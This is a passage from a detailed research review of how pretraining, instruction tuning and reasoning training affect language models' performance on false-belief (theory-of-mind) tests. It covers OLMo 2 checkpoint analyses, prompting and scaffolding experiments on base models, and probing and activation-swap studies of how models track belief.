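These log-odds compare the probability that an answer is correct with the probability that it is wrong, unlike the earlier ones, which compare two locations. They use natural logarithms. If a base model gets 60% of a set of passages right, its odds of being correct are 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. Adding 0.33 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^0.33, or about 1.39, which gives 2.09. As a probability, that is 2.09/3.09, or 68%, with an interval from 62% to 73%. The reasoning coefficient raises 60% to 76%, with an interval from 62% to 86%.

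The same coefficient means less near the top of the scale. A base model that started at 90% would rise only to 93%.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues describe these as overall gains, but they probably apply only to false-belief stories that end in "thinks". Their regression lets the effect of tuning differ between kinds of passage. With the usual coding, the coefficient for tuning then gives the effect for one reference kind of passage, and further coefficients give the differences for the other kinds.

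Their figures for the verb support this reading. They report that the implicit cue lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by 1.11 and that its effect was 2.07 higher on true-belief stories than on false-belief ones. If −1.11 is the effect on false-belief stories, the effect on true-belief stories is −1.11 + 2.07 = +0.96, a substantial benefit. If −1.11 is the average over both kinds of story, the effect on true-belief stories is −1.11 + 1.035, or about −0.08, which is no benefit. The researchers say that implicit cues helped on true-belief stories, so the first calculation must be roughly right.

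On false-belief stories, the implicit cue ("goes" rather than "thinks") lowered base models' log-odds of answering correctly by 1.11. Instruction tuning reduced this drop by 0.37 (interval 0.02 to 0.72), to 0.74, while reasoning training increased it by 1.09 (interval 0.24 to 1.93), to 2.20. The odds of a correct answer were therefore about three times as high with "thinks" as with "goes" for base models, about twice as high for instruction-tuned models and about nine times as high for reasoning models.

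Adding the coefficients gives the change from the base model for each kind of passage. The percentages show the effect this change would have on a base model that started at 50%.

| Passage | Instruction-tuned version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| False belief, "thinks" | +0.33 (50% to 58%) | +0.74 (50% to 68%) |
| False belief, "goes" | +0.70 (50% to 67%) | −0.35 (50% to 41%) |
| True belief, "thinks" | Not reported | −0.19 (50% to 45%) |

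The two negative totals each combine two imprecise estimates, so they are too uncertain to establish that reasoning versions were worse than base models on those passages. The intervals do support the conclusion that the improvement on false-belief stories with "thinks" did not extend to the same stories with "goes" or to true-belief stories with "thinks". Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that reasoning training specialises a model in explicit false-belief stories at the expense of broader ability.

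That conclusion rests on few models. The sample included reasoning versions from only two families, Olmo 3 and Qwen 3, in two sizes each, so the result could reflect something peculiar to those two developers' methods. Log-odds scoring also did not let the models reason in writing. When de Haan and colleagues let reasoning models reason in writing before answering, those models handled altered stories better than the one model they tested with reasoning turned off. The result therefore applies to reasoning models that respond without reasoning first, and it may not hold for the way people use these models.

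Instruction tuning weakened the crossover but did not remove it. Rivière and colleagues found that in OLMo 2 the effect of "thinks" persisted through post-training, even as other scores improved.

### Why the two studies disagree about tuning

Trott, Taylor and colleagues predicted each model's accuracy, averaged across all kinds of passage. If tuning made a model 10 points better on false-belief stories and 10 points worse on true-belief ones, that average wouldn't change. The coefficient of 0.33, if it applies to explicit false-belief stories, would reflect only the gain. Both groups could therefore be right about what they measured.

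One regression also used only 41 averages, while Kouwenhoven and colleagues' used thousands of individual answers, which makes a small effect much easier to find. But those answers are not independent. A model that misunderstands the wine story will probably get several of its 16 versions wrong for the same reason, and the regression did not account for which of the 12 plots each answer came from. It accounted for some model families being better than others in general, but not for tuning helping some families more than others. Its intervals are therefore probably too narrow. The interval for instruction tuning begins at 0.07, so a more cautious analysis might well have given one that included zero.

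Finally, OLMo 2 was the only family in both main samples. The others were different families or different generations of the same family, such as Gemma 2 in one study and Gemma 3 in the other. Developers change their tuning methods between generations, so tuning may not affect all models the same way.

A fairly simple analysis could resolve most of this. For each matched pair, an analyst would subtract the base model's log-odds from the tuned model's on every passage, then estimate the average difference for each of the four kinds of passage, letting that difference vary by model family and plot.

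### What the results mean for the cooperation hypothesis

Van Duijn and colleagues had suggested that instruction tuning rewards models for coordinating with another person's perspective, much as social life rewards children for doing so. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested this and expected instruction-tuned versions to benefit most clearly. They call the answer "nuanced" because tuning helped, but scores still depended heavily on the kind of passage.

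The best evidence for the hypothesis is the gain on false-belief stories with an implicit cue, where the verb doesn't help the model. The estimated gain on these stories is about twice as large as on the explicit versions. If tuning had only strengthened the association between "thinks" and mistakes, the explicit versions should have improved more.

But a change unrelated to perspective-taking could produce the same gain. If tuning made models more inclined to name the original location, they would do better on false-belief stories and worse on true-belief ones. Their average accuracy would stay about the same, which is what Trott, Taylor and colleagues found. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that post-training either lowered OLMo 2's true-belief scores or left them unchanged. This is consistent with such a shift, but results from one model family can't establish that it happened in others.

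The reasoning versions' results also count against the hypothesis, but only mildly. Reasoning training rewards correct answers rather than cooperation, yet on false-belief stories ending in "thinks", the reasoning versions had a larger estimated gain than the instruction-tuned versions. However, the intervals overlap, and the reasoning versions had usually been through other tuning as well.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues' regression found no effect of tuning, which doesn't refute the hypothesis but limits how strong the effect can be. If tuning taught models a general skill of taking other people's perspectives, tuned models should have done better on both true-belief and false-belief stories, and the average would have risen. OLMo 2 13B also reached the top score in the sample without any post-training, so a model doesn't need tuning to score that high.

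Neither group checked whether tuning improved answers about beliefs more than answers about plain facts. In their 2022 study, Trott and colleagues asked participants where the object was at the start and end of the story, and GPT-3 got both questions right on 86% of the passages. Asking matched base and tuned models these two questions would show whether the tuned models had become better at following beliefs or just at following stories.

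Both studies also combine the stages of post-training, so a loss at one stage could hide a gain from preference training at another. Preference training is the stage that most resembles a reward for cooperation.

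## OLMo 2 measured at each stage of its training

Comparing a base model with its tuned version shows the combined effect of all the later training. To measure the effect of each stage, researchers need copies of the same model from before and after every stage, and OLMo 2 is one of the few model families that has them. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) lists checkpoints from at least every 1,000 training steps in its code repository, *OLMo*. The 13B model (13 billion parameters) took 596,057 steps, so it has roughly 600 checkpoints from pretraining alone. Ai2 also released the models produced by SFT, DPO and RLVR, along with the data for each stage.

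Public data also lets researchers trace an ability to particular texts. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes an experiment on the newer Olmo 3. Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty estimated which pretraining documents had most influenced the model's answers on SocialIQA, a test of everyday social reasoning. They then made the model "unlearn" the most influential works of literature, and its score fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. This result links some social reasoning directly to pretraining text, although SocialIQA is not a false-belief test.

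The evidence on false beliefs comes from two groups that ran OLMo 2 checkpoints on the 192 passages. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested the 1B, 7B, 13B and 32B models, and Rivière and colleagues tested the three smallest.

### What pretraining had already produced

Kouwenhoven and colleagues report accuracy at the last checkpoint of the main pretraining stage. This checkpoint is a cleaner starting point than the released base models because it comes before mid-training, when the developers added the FLAN instruction data.

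| Passage | 1B (% correct) | 7B (% correct) | 13B (% correct) | 32B (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "thinks" | 29 | 56 | 94 | 98 |
| False belief, "goes" | 25 | 4 | 54 | 83 |
| True belief, "thinks" | 75 | 69 | 19 | 35 |
| True belief, "goes" | 77 | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| Average | 52 | 57 | 64 | 73 |

Every model except the smallest therefore showed the crossover between "thinks" and "goes" before any post-training. With "thinks", the 13B model got 94% of the false-belief passages right but only 19% of the true-belief ones.

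Accuracy on one kind of passage is a poor guide to whether a model responds to what David saw. A better one is how much more often it names the original location when he missed the move than when he watched it. On false-belief passages, naming the original location is correct, so its frequency is just the accuracy. On true-belief passages it is the error rate. With "thinks", the 13B model named the original location in 94% of false-belief passages and 81% of true-belief ones, a difference of about 13 percentage points. The same subtraction for the other models and the other verb gives these differences:

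| Ending | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thinks" | 4 | 25 | 13 | 33 |
| "Goes" | 2 | 4 | 44 | 58 |

The 13B model scored 94% on false-belief passages with "thinks" mostly because it tends to name the original location after that verb. With "goes", what David saw made a large difference to its answers. The model named the original location in 54% of the false-belief passages but only 10% of the matching true-belief passages, so its 54% score doesn't reflect guessing.

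What David saw hardly affected the 1B model's answers, but it affected the 32B model's substantially with either verb, changing them by an average of 46 points across the two. The adults' accuracy of 82.7% corresponds to a difference of about 65 points. So ordinary pretraining gave the largest model a difference about 70% as large as the adults' on these stories.

These differences are rough. They count only passages on which a model changed its answer, so they miss shifts too small to overcome a strong bias and probably understate the 13B model's response to the story after "thinks". Each of the 12 plots also contributes four passages to an accuracy figure, so misreading one plot can lower that figure by eight points.

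Kouwenhoven and colleagues also used a stricter score, which gives credit only if the model is right with both verbs. The 13B model can have got at most 19% of the true-belief passages right on that score. They argue that a model can fairly be credited with theory of mind only if it does equally well whatever the character knows. None of the four does. The 13B model comes closest, but averaged over the two verbs it got 74% of false-belief passages right and only 54% of true-belief ones.

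Rivière and colleagues place the emergence of the ability late in pretraining. Of the models they tested, only the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo 2 scored above chance. The 1B version did not, despite training on 4 trillion tokens, and neither did any Pythia model, including one with 12 billion parameters. The Pythia models were trained on only 299 billion tokens, though they also differ from OLMo 2 in their data and design. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that the 7B model first scored stably above chance earlier, after at least 300 billion tokens, but that its scores kept fluctuating. It learned English grammar much sooner, within 25 billion tokens.

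In the 13B model, accuracy on false-belief passages with "goes" jumped near the end of pretraining, just as accuracy on true-belief passages with "thinks" dropped. A growing tendency to name the original location would cause both changes. That tendency can't fully explain the model's answers, because the finished model still named the original location far more often when David had missed the move.

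### The character who always knows

In every story, Marta moves the wine herself, so she always knows where it is. Rivière and colleagues used this to check whether the 13B model distinguished between the two characters. In all 192 passages, they changed only the name in the last sentence, so that it read "Marta thinks the wine is in the" or the equivalent with "goes". With this change, the right answer is always "fridge", whatever David saw.

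At the end of pretraining, the 13B model favoured "garage" after "Marta thinks". The only other model to make this mistake was the smallest Pythia, with 14 million parameters. In Rivière and colleagues' regression, "thinks" made the odds of "garage" over "fridge" about nine times as high as "goes" did (a coefficient of 3.19 on a base-2 scale; 2^3.19 ≈ 9).

The verb's effect was expected by then, but David's knowledge also affected the answers about Marta, which is more troubling. The odds of "garage" in those answers were about two and a half times as high when David had missed the move. This should not have happened if the model had worked out what David believed and stored it as David's belief. The 13B model may partly have been responding to the kind of story, one where somebody misses something, without linking the mistake to the right person.

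The slightly odd wording of the altered passages may have contributed to the error. In the second-to-last sentence, David still comes home and wants the wine, so a reader might take a sudden "Marta thinks" as a hint that she is wrong. Testing people on the same passages would show how much of the error comes from the wording.

Rivière and colleagues also tested the model on plain facts by ending each passage with an unfinished sentence about where the object started, where it ended up, who put it in its first location or who moved it to the second. The 13B model learned to report both locations before it improved on the belief passages, and it reported them more accurately. One would expect this order if a model must follow events to follow beliefs about them.

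The model did worse on questions about who had moved the wine. It usually named Marta correctly as the person who moved it, but it also tended to name her as the person who had put it in the garage, when that was David. A model that always answered "Marta" would get the same results, so its success on the first question is little evidence that it tracked who did what. Rewording the questions so that they differed only in the location did not change this pattern.

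All of these results come from pretraining checkpoints. If post-training teaches a model to keep track of different people's perspectives, the errors about Marta should shrink after SFT or DPO. Running the same passages on those versions would test this directly, and more specifically than asking more questions about David.

### What SFT, DPO and RLVR changed

Walsh and colleagues report that SFT for the 13B model used about 939,000 prompts with sample responses. DPO used about 378,000 prompts, each with responses from several models. GPT-4o rated these responses for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and following instructions, and the developers trained OLMo 2 to prefer the top-rated response to one of the others. RLVR rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and compliance with checkable instructions, so any improvement on belief stories during this stage would be a side effect.

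The stages affected general benchmarks differently. DPO raised the 13B model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended responses, from 11.5% to 38.3%, while its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, stayed at 68%. RLVR then raised the model's score on grade-school mathematics from 82.3% to 87.4%.

On false-belief stories, Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that post-training helped the smaller models somewhat, and they credit SFT and DPO in particular. It helped the 32B model least, but that model had little room to improve, at 98% with "thinks" and 83% with "goes". They don't credit RLVR with any comparable gain. (OLMo 2's RLVR was a short final stage, so this says little about models that developers train extensively to reason before answering.)

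The 13B results are the best evidence that tuning added something. Rivière and colleagues found a marked improvement on false-belief passages with "goes", the condition they consider "most diagnostic of mentalizing", while accuracy with "thinks" barely changed. If tuning had only made the model more likely to name the original location, its accuracy on true-belief passages with "goes" should have fallen. But Kouwenhoven and colleagues report that post-training had little effect on the 13B model's true-belief scores. Together, the two studies suggest that the model's answers came to depend more on what David saw.

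The 32B model's answers, by contrast, came to depend less on what David saw. Its true-belief performance dropped sharply after post-training, while its false-belief performance hardly changed. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that a model this large may have memorised the usual plot of a false-belief story and relied on it. But at the end of pretraining, the same model answered 75% of true-belief passages with "goes" correctly, so the plot did not dominate its answers then. If memorisation is the explanation, post-training must have made the model rely on the plot more.

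The only other clear drop on true-belief stories was in the 1B model with "goes". Kouwenhoven and colleagues explain it separately, as the effect of pushing a model that had never learned the task. However, Ai2 trained both models that dropped, the 1B and the 32B, with a later version of its post-training recipe than it used for the 7B and 13B models. The later version had a revised SFT dataset and a different reinforcement learning algorithm. The data revisions removed mentions of date cutoffs and some wrong mathematics answers, which look unrelated to belief, so the recipe may well not have caused the drops. But four models in one family are too few to separate the effect of size from the effect of the recipe.

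The 13B gain is also hard to reconcile with the results of Trott, Taylor and colleagues, who found that the base and tuned 13B models both scored 74.5% overall. An improvement on one of the four kinds of passage, with no change on the others, should have raised the average. Because ten points on one kind of passage adds only 2.5 points to the average, small losses on the other kinds could have offset a modest gain, but not a large one.

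Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that the 13B model averaged 64% at the end of the main pretraining stage, ten points below the figure that Trott, Taylor and colleagues report for the released base model. Between these two checkpoints, Ai2 trained the model on its mid-training data four separate times and averaged the resulting models. Kouwenhoven and colleagues saw no clear change during mid-training, so the gap may come mostly from scoring, because they corrected for words that continue into longer ones and Trott, Taylor and colleagues did not. If the gap is real, though, some of the performance attributed to pretraining when base and tuned models are compared came from mid-training, which included millions of instructions with answers. Scoring both checkpoints by the same method would show whether the gap is real.

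### Adding and removing "thinks" inside the model

Kouwenhoven and colleagues then tested whether something inside a tuned model was responsible for the verb's effect. They chose OLMo 2 7B Instruct because its answers differed so much between the two endings. For each pair of passages differing only in the ending, they recorded the model's internal activity at the last word and subtracted the "goes" activity from the "thinks" activity. The average difference is a direction in the model's internal space, which they call a think vector. They added or subtracted this vector while the model processed a passage and measured the change in accuracy. They left the scenario being tested out of the average to avoid giving away an answer.

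The method worked best in layers 10 to 12.

| Passage | Direction added | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes" | More accurate | Less accurate |
| False belief, "thinks" | Less accurate | Less accurate |
| True belief, "goes" | Less accurate | More accurate |
| True belief, "thinks" | Little change | More accurate |

Nearly all of these results fit an account in which adding the direction pushes the model towards the original location and removing it pushes towards the current one. The exception is adding the direction to false-belief passages that already end in "thinks". The model was already answering almost all of those correctly, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect that doubling the signal merely disrupted the model.

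The direction therefore encodes the bias that comes with the verb. It shifts answers the same way whether or not David saw the wine being moved, so it does not represent what he knows. It may also reflect other differences in wording between the endings ("thinks the wine is in the" and "goes to get the wine from the"). Directions taken from "knows" or "believes" would help isolate the verb's effect.

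The experiment also suggests how the 7B model changed after pretraining. The pretrained model was right on 56% of false-belief passages containing "thinks", and the tuned version was right on nearly all of them. The pretrained model was also perfect on true-belief passages containing "goes", but the tuned version must have made some mistakes on these, because removing the direction raised its accuracy. A stronger bias towards the original location would produce both changes, so at least part of the 7B model's improvement on false beliefs may be a change of bias, unlike the 13B model's. Kouwenhoven and colleagues steered only the tuned version, so it remains open whether the same direction would have worked as well on the model before tuning.

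## Whether base models lack the ability or only the right prompt

A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability the test measures, or because the prompt didn't bring that ability out. Researchers use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to show an ability it already has, through prompting or light training. The difference between the two kinds of failure matters to a developer who hopes that leaving out assistant training will keep a system from modelling people. If the base model lacks only a suitable prompt, anyone who finds one can bring the ability out.

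If a base model answers correctly when the prompt contains neither the answer nor the reasoning needed to reach it, pretraining was enough. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, though it is more persuasive when the same prompt works on a similar task.

Successes also need checking, because worked examples can teach a rule that happens to give the right answers, such as naming the first colour in the story, and detailed guidance can supply part of the reasoning. Researchers can test for such a rule by changing the order and wording of the items. To test the effect of the guidance, they can remove it piece by piece, or give it to a model that should fail even with that help.

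### Asking a model and measuring it

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of measuring a model's knowledge of language. In the direct method, the experimenter feeds in a phrase such as "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. In the prompted method, the experimenter quotes the phrase, asks which word is most likely to come next, and compares the probabilities of the same two words. A perfect answer to the question would match the direct measurement, but training doesn't guarantee a match. The prompted method requires the model to interpret a question and report its prediction, as well as make it.

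The study used four tasks: predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible of two endings (an archer releases an arrow or an interview), judging whether a sentence is good English, and picking the better of two sentences. Each task had a direct version and three prompted ones. The direct version did best in nearly every case. Direct and prompted results also agreed less as the task and the wording moved further from next-word prediction.

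Hu and Levy concluded that failing on prompts like these does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge. They tried only three kinds of prompt and gave no worked examples, though examples might have closed some of the gap. At least five of their six models were tuned (the sixth, text-curie-001, is not on OpenAI's list of base models), so tuned models have trouble with such questions too.

The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction between what a model knows and how it behaves. He argues that people make slips they would correct with more time, but extra time doesn't help a language model, so its failures are failures of competence. Hu and Levy suggest treating the model's probabilities for sentences as its competence and its responses to prompts as its performance. They also point out that worked examples or written reasoning can correct a model's errors.

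That second point seems the better reply. The parameters and the prompt together fix the model's probabilities, so ability can't be separated from performance within a single prompt. But a claim about ability is a claim about the parameters, and the same parameters can fail with one prompt and succeed with another. Written reasoning also gives the model more computation before it answers, which is roughly the extra time that Katzir thought useless.

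Log-odds scoring of an unfinished false-belief passage is a direct measurement in this sense. Trott, Taylor and colleagues used it on 41 models and found that size predicted accuracy but tuning did not, whereas the large gain from tuning PaLM came from a test made of true-or-false questions. This pattern would be expected if much of the apparent benefit of tuning came from helping models answer questions. That can't explain all of it, because Rivière and colleagues also scored passages directly and found that post-trained models did clearly better on false-belief passages that end with an action.

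### Why small models lose more

Developmental psychologists have long worried that a test can be hard for reasons unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. A child may understand what a character believes but fail to follow the question, remember the story or hold back a tempting answer. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) call these extra difficulties task demands. For example, turning sums into word problems adds a demand that has little to do with arithmetic, whereas using bigger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

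They predicted that such demands would hurt weaker models more than stronger ones, just as they hurt younger children more than older ones. To test this, they gave 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters the same problems in an easier and a harder format. For number analogies and trick questions, the models had to write the answer in the harder format, while in the easier one the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to listed answers. (In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, though $3 is tempting.) For word prediction and grammar, the harder format was a question about the text and the easier one was a direct measurement of the model's probabilities, much as in Hu and Levy's work.

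The gap between the formats was smaller in larger models. This effect was clear for the analogies (p = 0.009) and word prediction (p = 0.005), borderline for grammar (p = 0.046) and not significant for the trick questions, where larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer. In the Pythia models, the gaps barely changed with size, perhaps because their developers trained them on much less text. Hu and Frank also tested ten checkpoints of OLMo 7B on the analogies and word prediction, and the easier format revealed both abilities earlier in training.

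The study gives theory of mind as one of its opening examples but does not test it. If the result carries over, question-based belief tests will make the ability seem to emerge at larger model sizes and later in pretraining than it really does. The OLMo 2 checkpoint results should be less affected because they are based on log-odds. The study tested only base models, so it leaves open whether tuning reduces task demands. That would not be surprising, since supervised fine-tuning largely trains models to respond to requests.

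### Worked examples and step-by-step prompts in 2023

*Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting* (Moghaddam and Honey, 2023) was an early attempt to raise theory-of-mind scores by prompting alone. Moghaddam and Honey adapted 16 short stories from brain-imaging research. In one, Sarah leaves her shoes under her dress and goes shopping. Her sister borrows the shoes and puts them back under Sarah's bed. The question is whether Sarah, when she gets ready, assumes the shoes are under her dress.

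Four OpenAI models answered each question 20 times with each of four prompts: the question alone, the question followed by "Let's think step by step", the question after two worked examples with written reasoning, and the question with both the examples and that instruction. The approximate figures below come from subtracting the reported gains.

| Model | Post-training | Question alone (% correct) | Examples plus step-by-step instruction (% correct) |
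|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | Supervised fine-tuning | About 68 | No improvement |
| text-davinci-003 | Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF | About 63 | 83 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF | About 50 | 91 |
| GPT-4 | RLHF | About 79 | 100 |

Moghaddam and Honey tested four language models on theory-of-mind questions, on which people scored 87%. The prompts they tried improved the scores of the three models trained with RLHF but not the score of the one trained without it, so they suggested that RLHF might be what lets a model use such prompts. A single model without RLHF is weak evidence for that. That model had also been tuned, so the experiment provides no evidence about base models.

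Many of the wrong answers behind GPT-3.5-turbo's low starting score were refusals to commit, such as saying there was not enough information to tell. Moghaddam and Honey think this may come from training that OpenAI designed to make the model careful. If they are right, post-training can hide an ability as well as reveal it, and a tuned model may need the right prompt as much as a base model does.

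They also tested whether the models were simply copying the reasoning in the examples, using the ten cases that a model nearly always got wrong without help (four for GPT-4 and six for text-davinci-003). Worked examples about photographs or the consequences of an event improved the answers, even though nobody in them had a mistaken belief. The examples therefore seem to have led the models to reason in writing, rather than giving them a pattern for false-belief stories.

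Sarıtaş and colleagues conclude in their review that worked examples generally help models on theory-of-mind tests. But they also describe a study of ten models, including GPT-4, in which prompts for step-by-step reasoning without examples did not improve scores and sometimes lowered them.

### Four examples for base models

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, by Oliver Steele, Jiangtao Wen and Yuxing Han, reports the prompting experiments on base models that the 2023 work lacked. Its simpler task states a belief and a conflicting fact: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". The two statements appear in random order, which exposes a model that just repeats the last colour it read.

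Without worked examples, base models tended to do that. Their accuracy rose to between 95% and 100% when four worked examples preceded the test item. The examples used different verbs and sentence patterns from the test items, so a model couldn't succeed by learning which clause to copy from. This is good evidence that pretraining had already taught these models to distinguish a stated belief from a stated fact.

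This evidence is stronger for some models than for others. Elsewhere in the paper, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B answered 82% of the belief questions correctly but reached the researchers' accuracy thresholds on only one of five item samples, while the 14-billion-parameter version reached them on all five. The task is also easy for a belief test, because the text states what Anna believes, so models don't have to infer it.

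Qwen2.5-3B failed, and the examples made its answers about belief worse. It picked up a strategy that depended on the order of the sentences. But four examples helped the same model on another task, in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The model must say what colour Carol thinks the cup is. Without examples, it was right 87% of the time, but its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on which painter went last. With four examples, it still scored 87%, and the order no longer mattered.

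Steele and his co-authors conclude that the 3B model could already infer a character's belief from what the character saw and only needed the right prompt to show it, but that it could not keep track of a belief and a conflicting fact at the same time. The first result makes the second more persuasive because it shows that the model was not too small to learn from examples. Still, Hu and Frank's results are a reason not to treat the failure as final, since a small model's failure is weaker evidence of a missing ability than a large model's failure on the same test.

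### One second-order item and its scaffold

The harder task tests second-order belief. In a typical item, Ben thinks a cup is blue, but Anna "knows the cup is actually red". The model must complete the sentence "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is".

The right answer is "blue". Qwen2.5-7B scored 9% on these items as a base model and 94% after tuning. Base models of every size, up to 32 billion parameters, failed by giving the cup's true colour.

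Part of that 85-point difference comes from the test format. The tuned model succeeded in its chat format but scored near chance when it had to complete the bare text. If near chance means about 50%, the difference is roughly 40 points when both models complete the same text, and the switch to chat accounts for the rest. Even those 40 points may not reflect better understanding, because a model that stopped favouring the true colour and guessed instead would also go from 9% to 50%.

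The difficulty also arises in nested contexts that don't involve minds. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) tested contexts such as a painting of a photograph, where an object can have one colour in the painting and another in the photograph. They had to reword the painting prompt before the answers were reliable enough to study.

The researchers then tried to get the second-order answer from the base models by prompting. Plain worked examples did little. What worked was a scaffold, meaning text that leads the model through the problem in stages. The shorter of their two scaffolds names two steps, first Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it. The paper describes the scaffolds without printing their wording, but an invented version of the shorter one might put these lines just before the unfinished sentence:

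> Step 1: work out what Ben believes. Step 2: work out what Anna thinks Ben believes.

| Prompt | Base 7B (% correct) | Base 14B (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Bare text | 9 | Not reported |
| Plain worked examples | 11 | 37 |
| Two-step scaffold | 99 | 100 |
| Full scaffold | 100 | 100 |

The 14B model's 37% with plain examples mostly reflected the order of the sentences.

The plain examples did not help the 7B model, even though they show what kind of answer to give and sentence completion is already the format that suits a base model best. The model could therefore already respond in the right format, and whatever it lacked had more to do with how to approach the problem. This counts against the idea that tuning mainly teaches format.

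### Whether the scaffold does the reasoning

One objection is that dividing the problem into steps is the hard part, so a model that succeeds with a scaffold may still be unable to solve the problem alone. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* addresses this with the shorter scaffold, which omits the full version's rule for selecting the answer. Removing the rule lowered the 7B model's score by one percentage point and didn't change the 14B model's. The researchers infer that the base models were combining the two beliefs themselves when cued, and not just carrying out a stated rule. They acknowledge that they haven't tested whether a base model combines the beliefs at all without a scaffold. On the paper's summary page, they describe the original failure as "largely an elicitation gap".

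That deals with the rule but not with the division into steps. The second step is very easy because, in every item, Anna is right about what Ben believes. Once the scaffold has directed a model to Ben's belief, the model can answer correctly by repeating it, without representing Anna's view.

One further experiment avoids this by using a story about deception in which the nested belief differs from the ordinary one. The 14B base model, given worked examples and no scaffold, answered these items reliably enough for the researchers to study how it did so. Base models also reported a nested belief 96% of the time when the text stated it outright. These results suggest that pretraining can teach a model to keep a belief about a belief separate from an ordinary belief, at least at 14 billion parameters. But no other model handled the deception story well enough to study, and reporting a stated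 nested belief is easier than inferring one.

Neither side of this argument addresses an ambiguity in the original item, which doesn't establish that Anna knows what Ben thinks. She knows the cup is red, and people often assume that others know what they know, so "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is red" is a sensible continuation. The word "actually" suggests that Anna knows about Ben's mistake, and a tuned model may be better at inferring what the test writer intends. A scaffold that mentions Anna's view of Ben's belief could give a base model the same hint. In that case, the 9% would partly reflect a different reading of the story, and the scaffold would have cleared up the ambiguity rather than uncovered a hidden ability or supplied the reasoning.

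The other version of the task has less of this problem. One character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and a second character moves it, so the second has good reason to think the first is mistaken. Tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 97% on this version. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which scored 88% on the colour items, fell to between 57% and 65% and was mostly guessing by position. The reported results for this version are all from tuned models. Running the base models on it, with and without the two steps, would show how much of their failure came from the wording about Anna.

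The 7B and 14B base models appear to have the parts of second-order reasoning, and the tuned 7B model needs less help to put them together. At first order, the researchers also intervened inside the models and found much the same machinery before and after tuning. It would help to know how the 3B base model, which couldn't keep even one stated belief apart from reality, does with the two-step scaffold. If it also reached 99%, the scaffold would probably be supplying most of the reasoning. If it still failed, the larger models' success would have to depend on something they had learned in pretraining and the 3B model had not.

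## Whether tuning changes the internal mechanisms that track belief

If tuning only draws out an ability that a base model already has, the parts of the network that track a character's belief should be much the same before and after tuning. If tuning adds the ability, some of those parts should be missing from the base model or work differently there. Scores alone can't distinguish these two cases, so several groups have examined the models' internal mechanisms.

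### Reading activations and swapping them

As a model processes text, each layer produces thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some fact about the text from these activations, without changing the model. If the probe is accurate on stories it wasn't trained on, the activations contain that fact in a form that a simple classifier can extract.

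Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) probed for belief with stories like one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. A statement about the pitcher follows, and the probe must predict whether Noor would believe it.

| Noor and the swap | Statement | True? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees it | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
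| Sees it | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| Misses it | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| Misses it | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | Yes |

The answer depends on both whether the statement is true and what Noor saw. A linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum of the activations, is bad at combining two facts like these, so high accuracy suggests that the model has already combined them. In a tuned Mistral 7B, the probe could not predict Noor's belief from most attention heads, but its accuracy was over 80% for a group of heads in the middle layers.

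An interchange intervention, like the swaps Sahin and colleagues made between stories about a food truck, tests whether the model uses the information. Researchers copy part of the activations from one run into another and check whether the answer changes. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, for example, the model reads that Anna believes a cup is blue and completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue". If copying activations from a run in which the colour was red changes the answer to "red", those activations carry the colour.

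Copying all the activations at a token would carry over much besides the colour, so the researchers looked for a small part that was enough. If h is the list of activations in the blue run and h′ is the list in the red run, the model continues from

h + RRᵀ(h′ − h)

where the columns of R are a few directions in the space of possible activations. Multiplying by RRᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along those directions. An optimisation procedure chooses the directions that best change the answer while the model's own parameters stay fixed, and the researchers then test them on new items.

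### A store for the colour and a switch for the question

Steele and his co-authors used texts in which Anna believes the cup is blue but it is really red, and found two components, which they call a value slot and a router.

The value slot holds a colour without marking it as believed or real. The researchers searched for directions that changed the model's answer about Anna's belief, then tried the same directions on the question about the cup's real colour. In the base version of Qwen2.5 14B, the directions had 95% as much effect on the real-colour question as on the belief question. The figures for the base versions of Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B were 89% and 87%.

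The router selects which colour the model gives, and it acts at the end of the question. To find it, the researchers took activations from a separate text about someone's belief about a different object in a third colour, such as a green bowl. They copied a few directions of these activations into a question that the model would otherwise have answered with the cup's real colour. In every case the answer changed to "blue", the colour Anna believed the cup to be. The copied directions therefore did not carry a colour, since that would have made the answer "green". Activations from a text about reality made the model answer belief questions with the real colour just as reliably. The two routers are distinct, since using one in place of the other had at most 16% of the effect of the correct one in the main base models.

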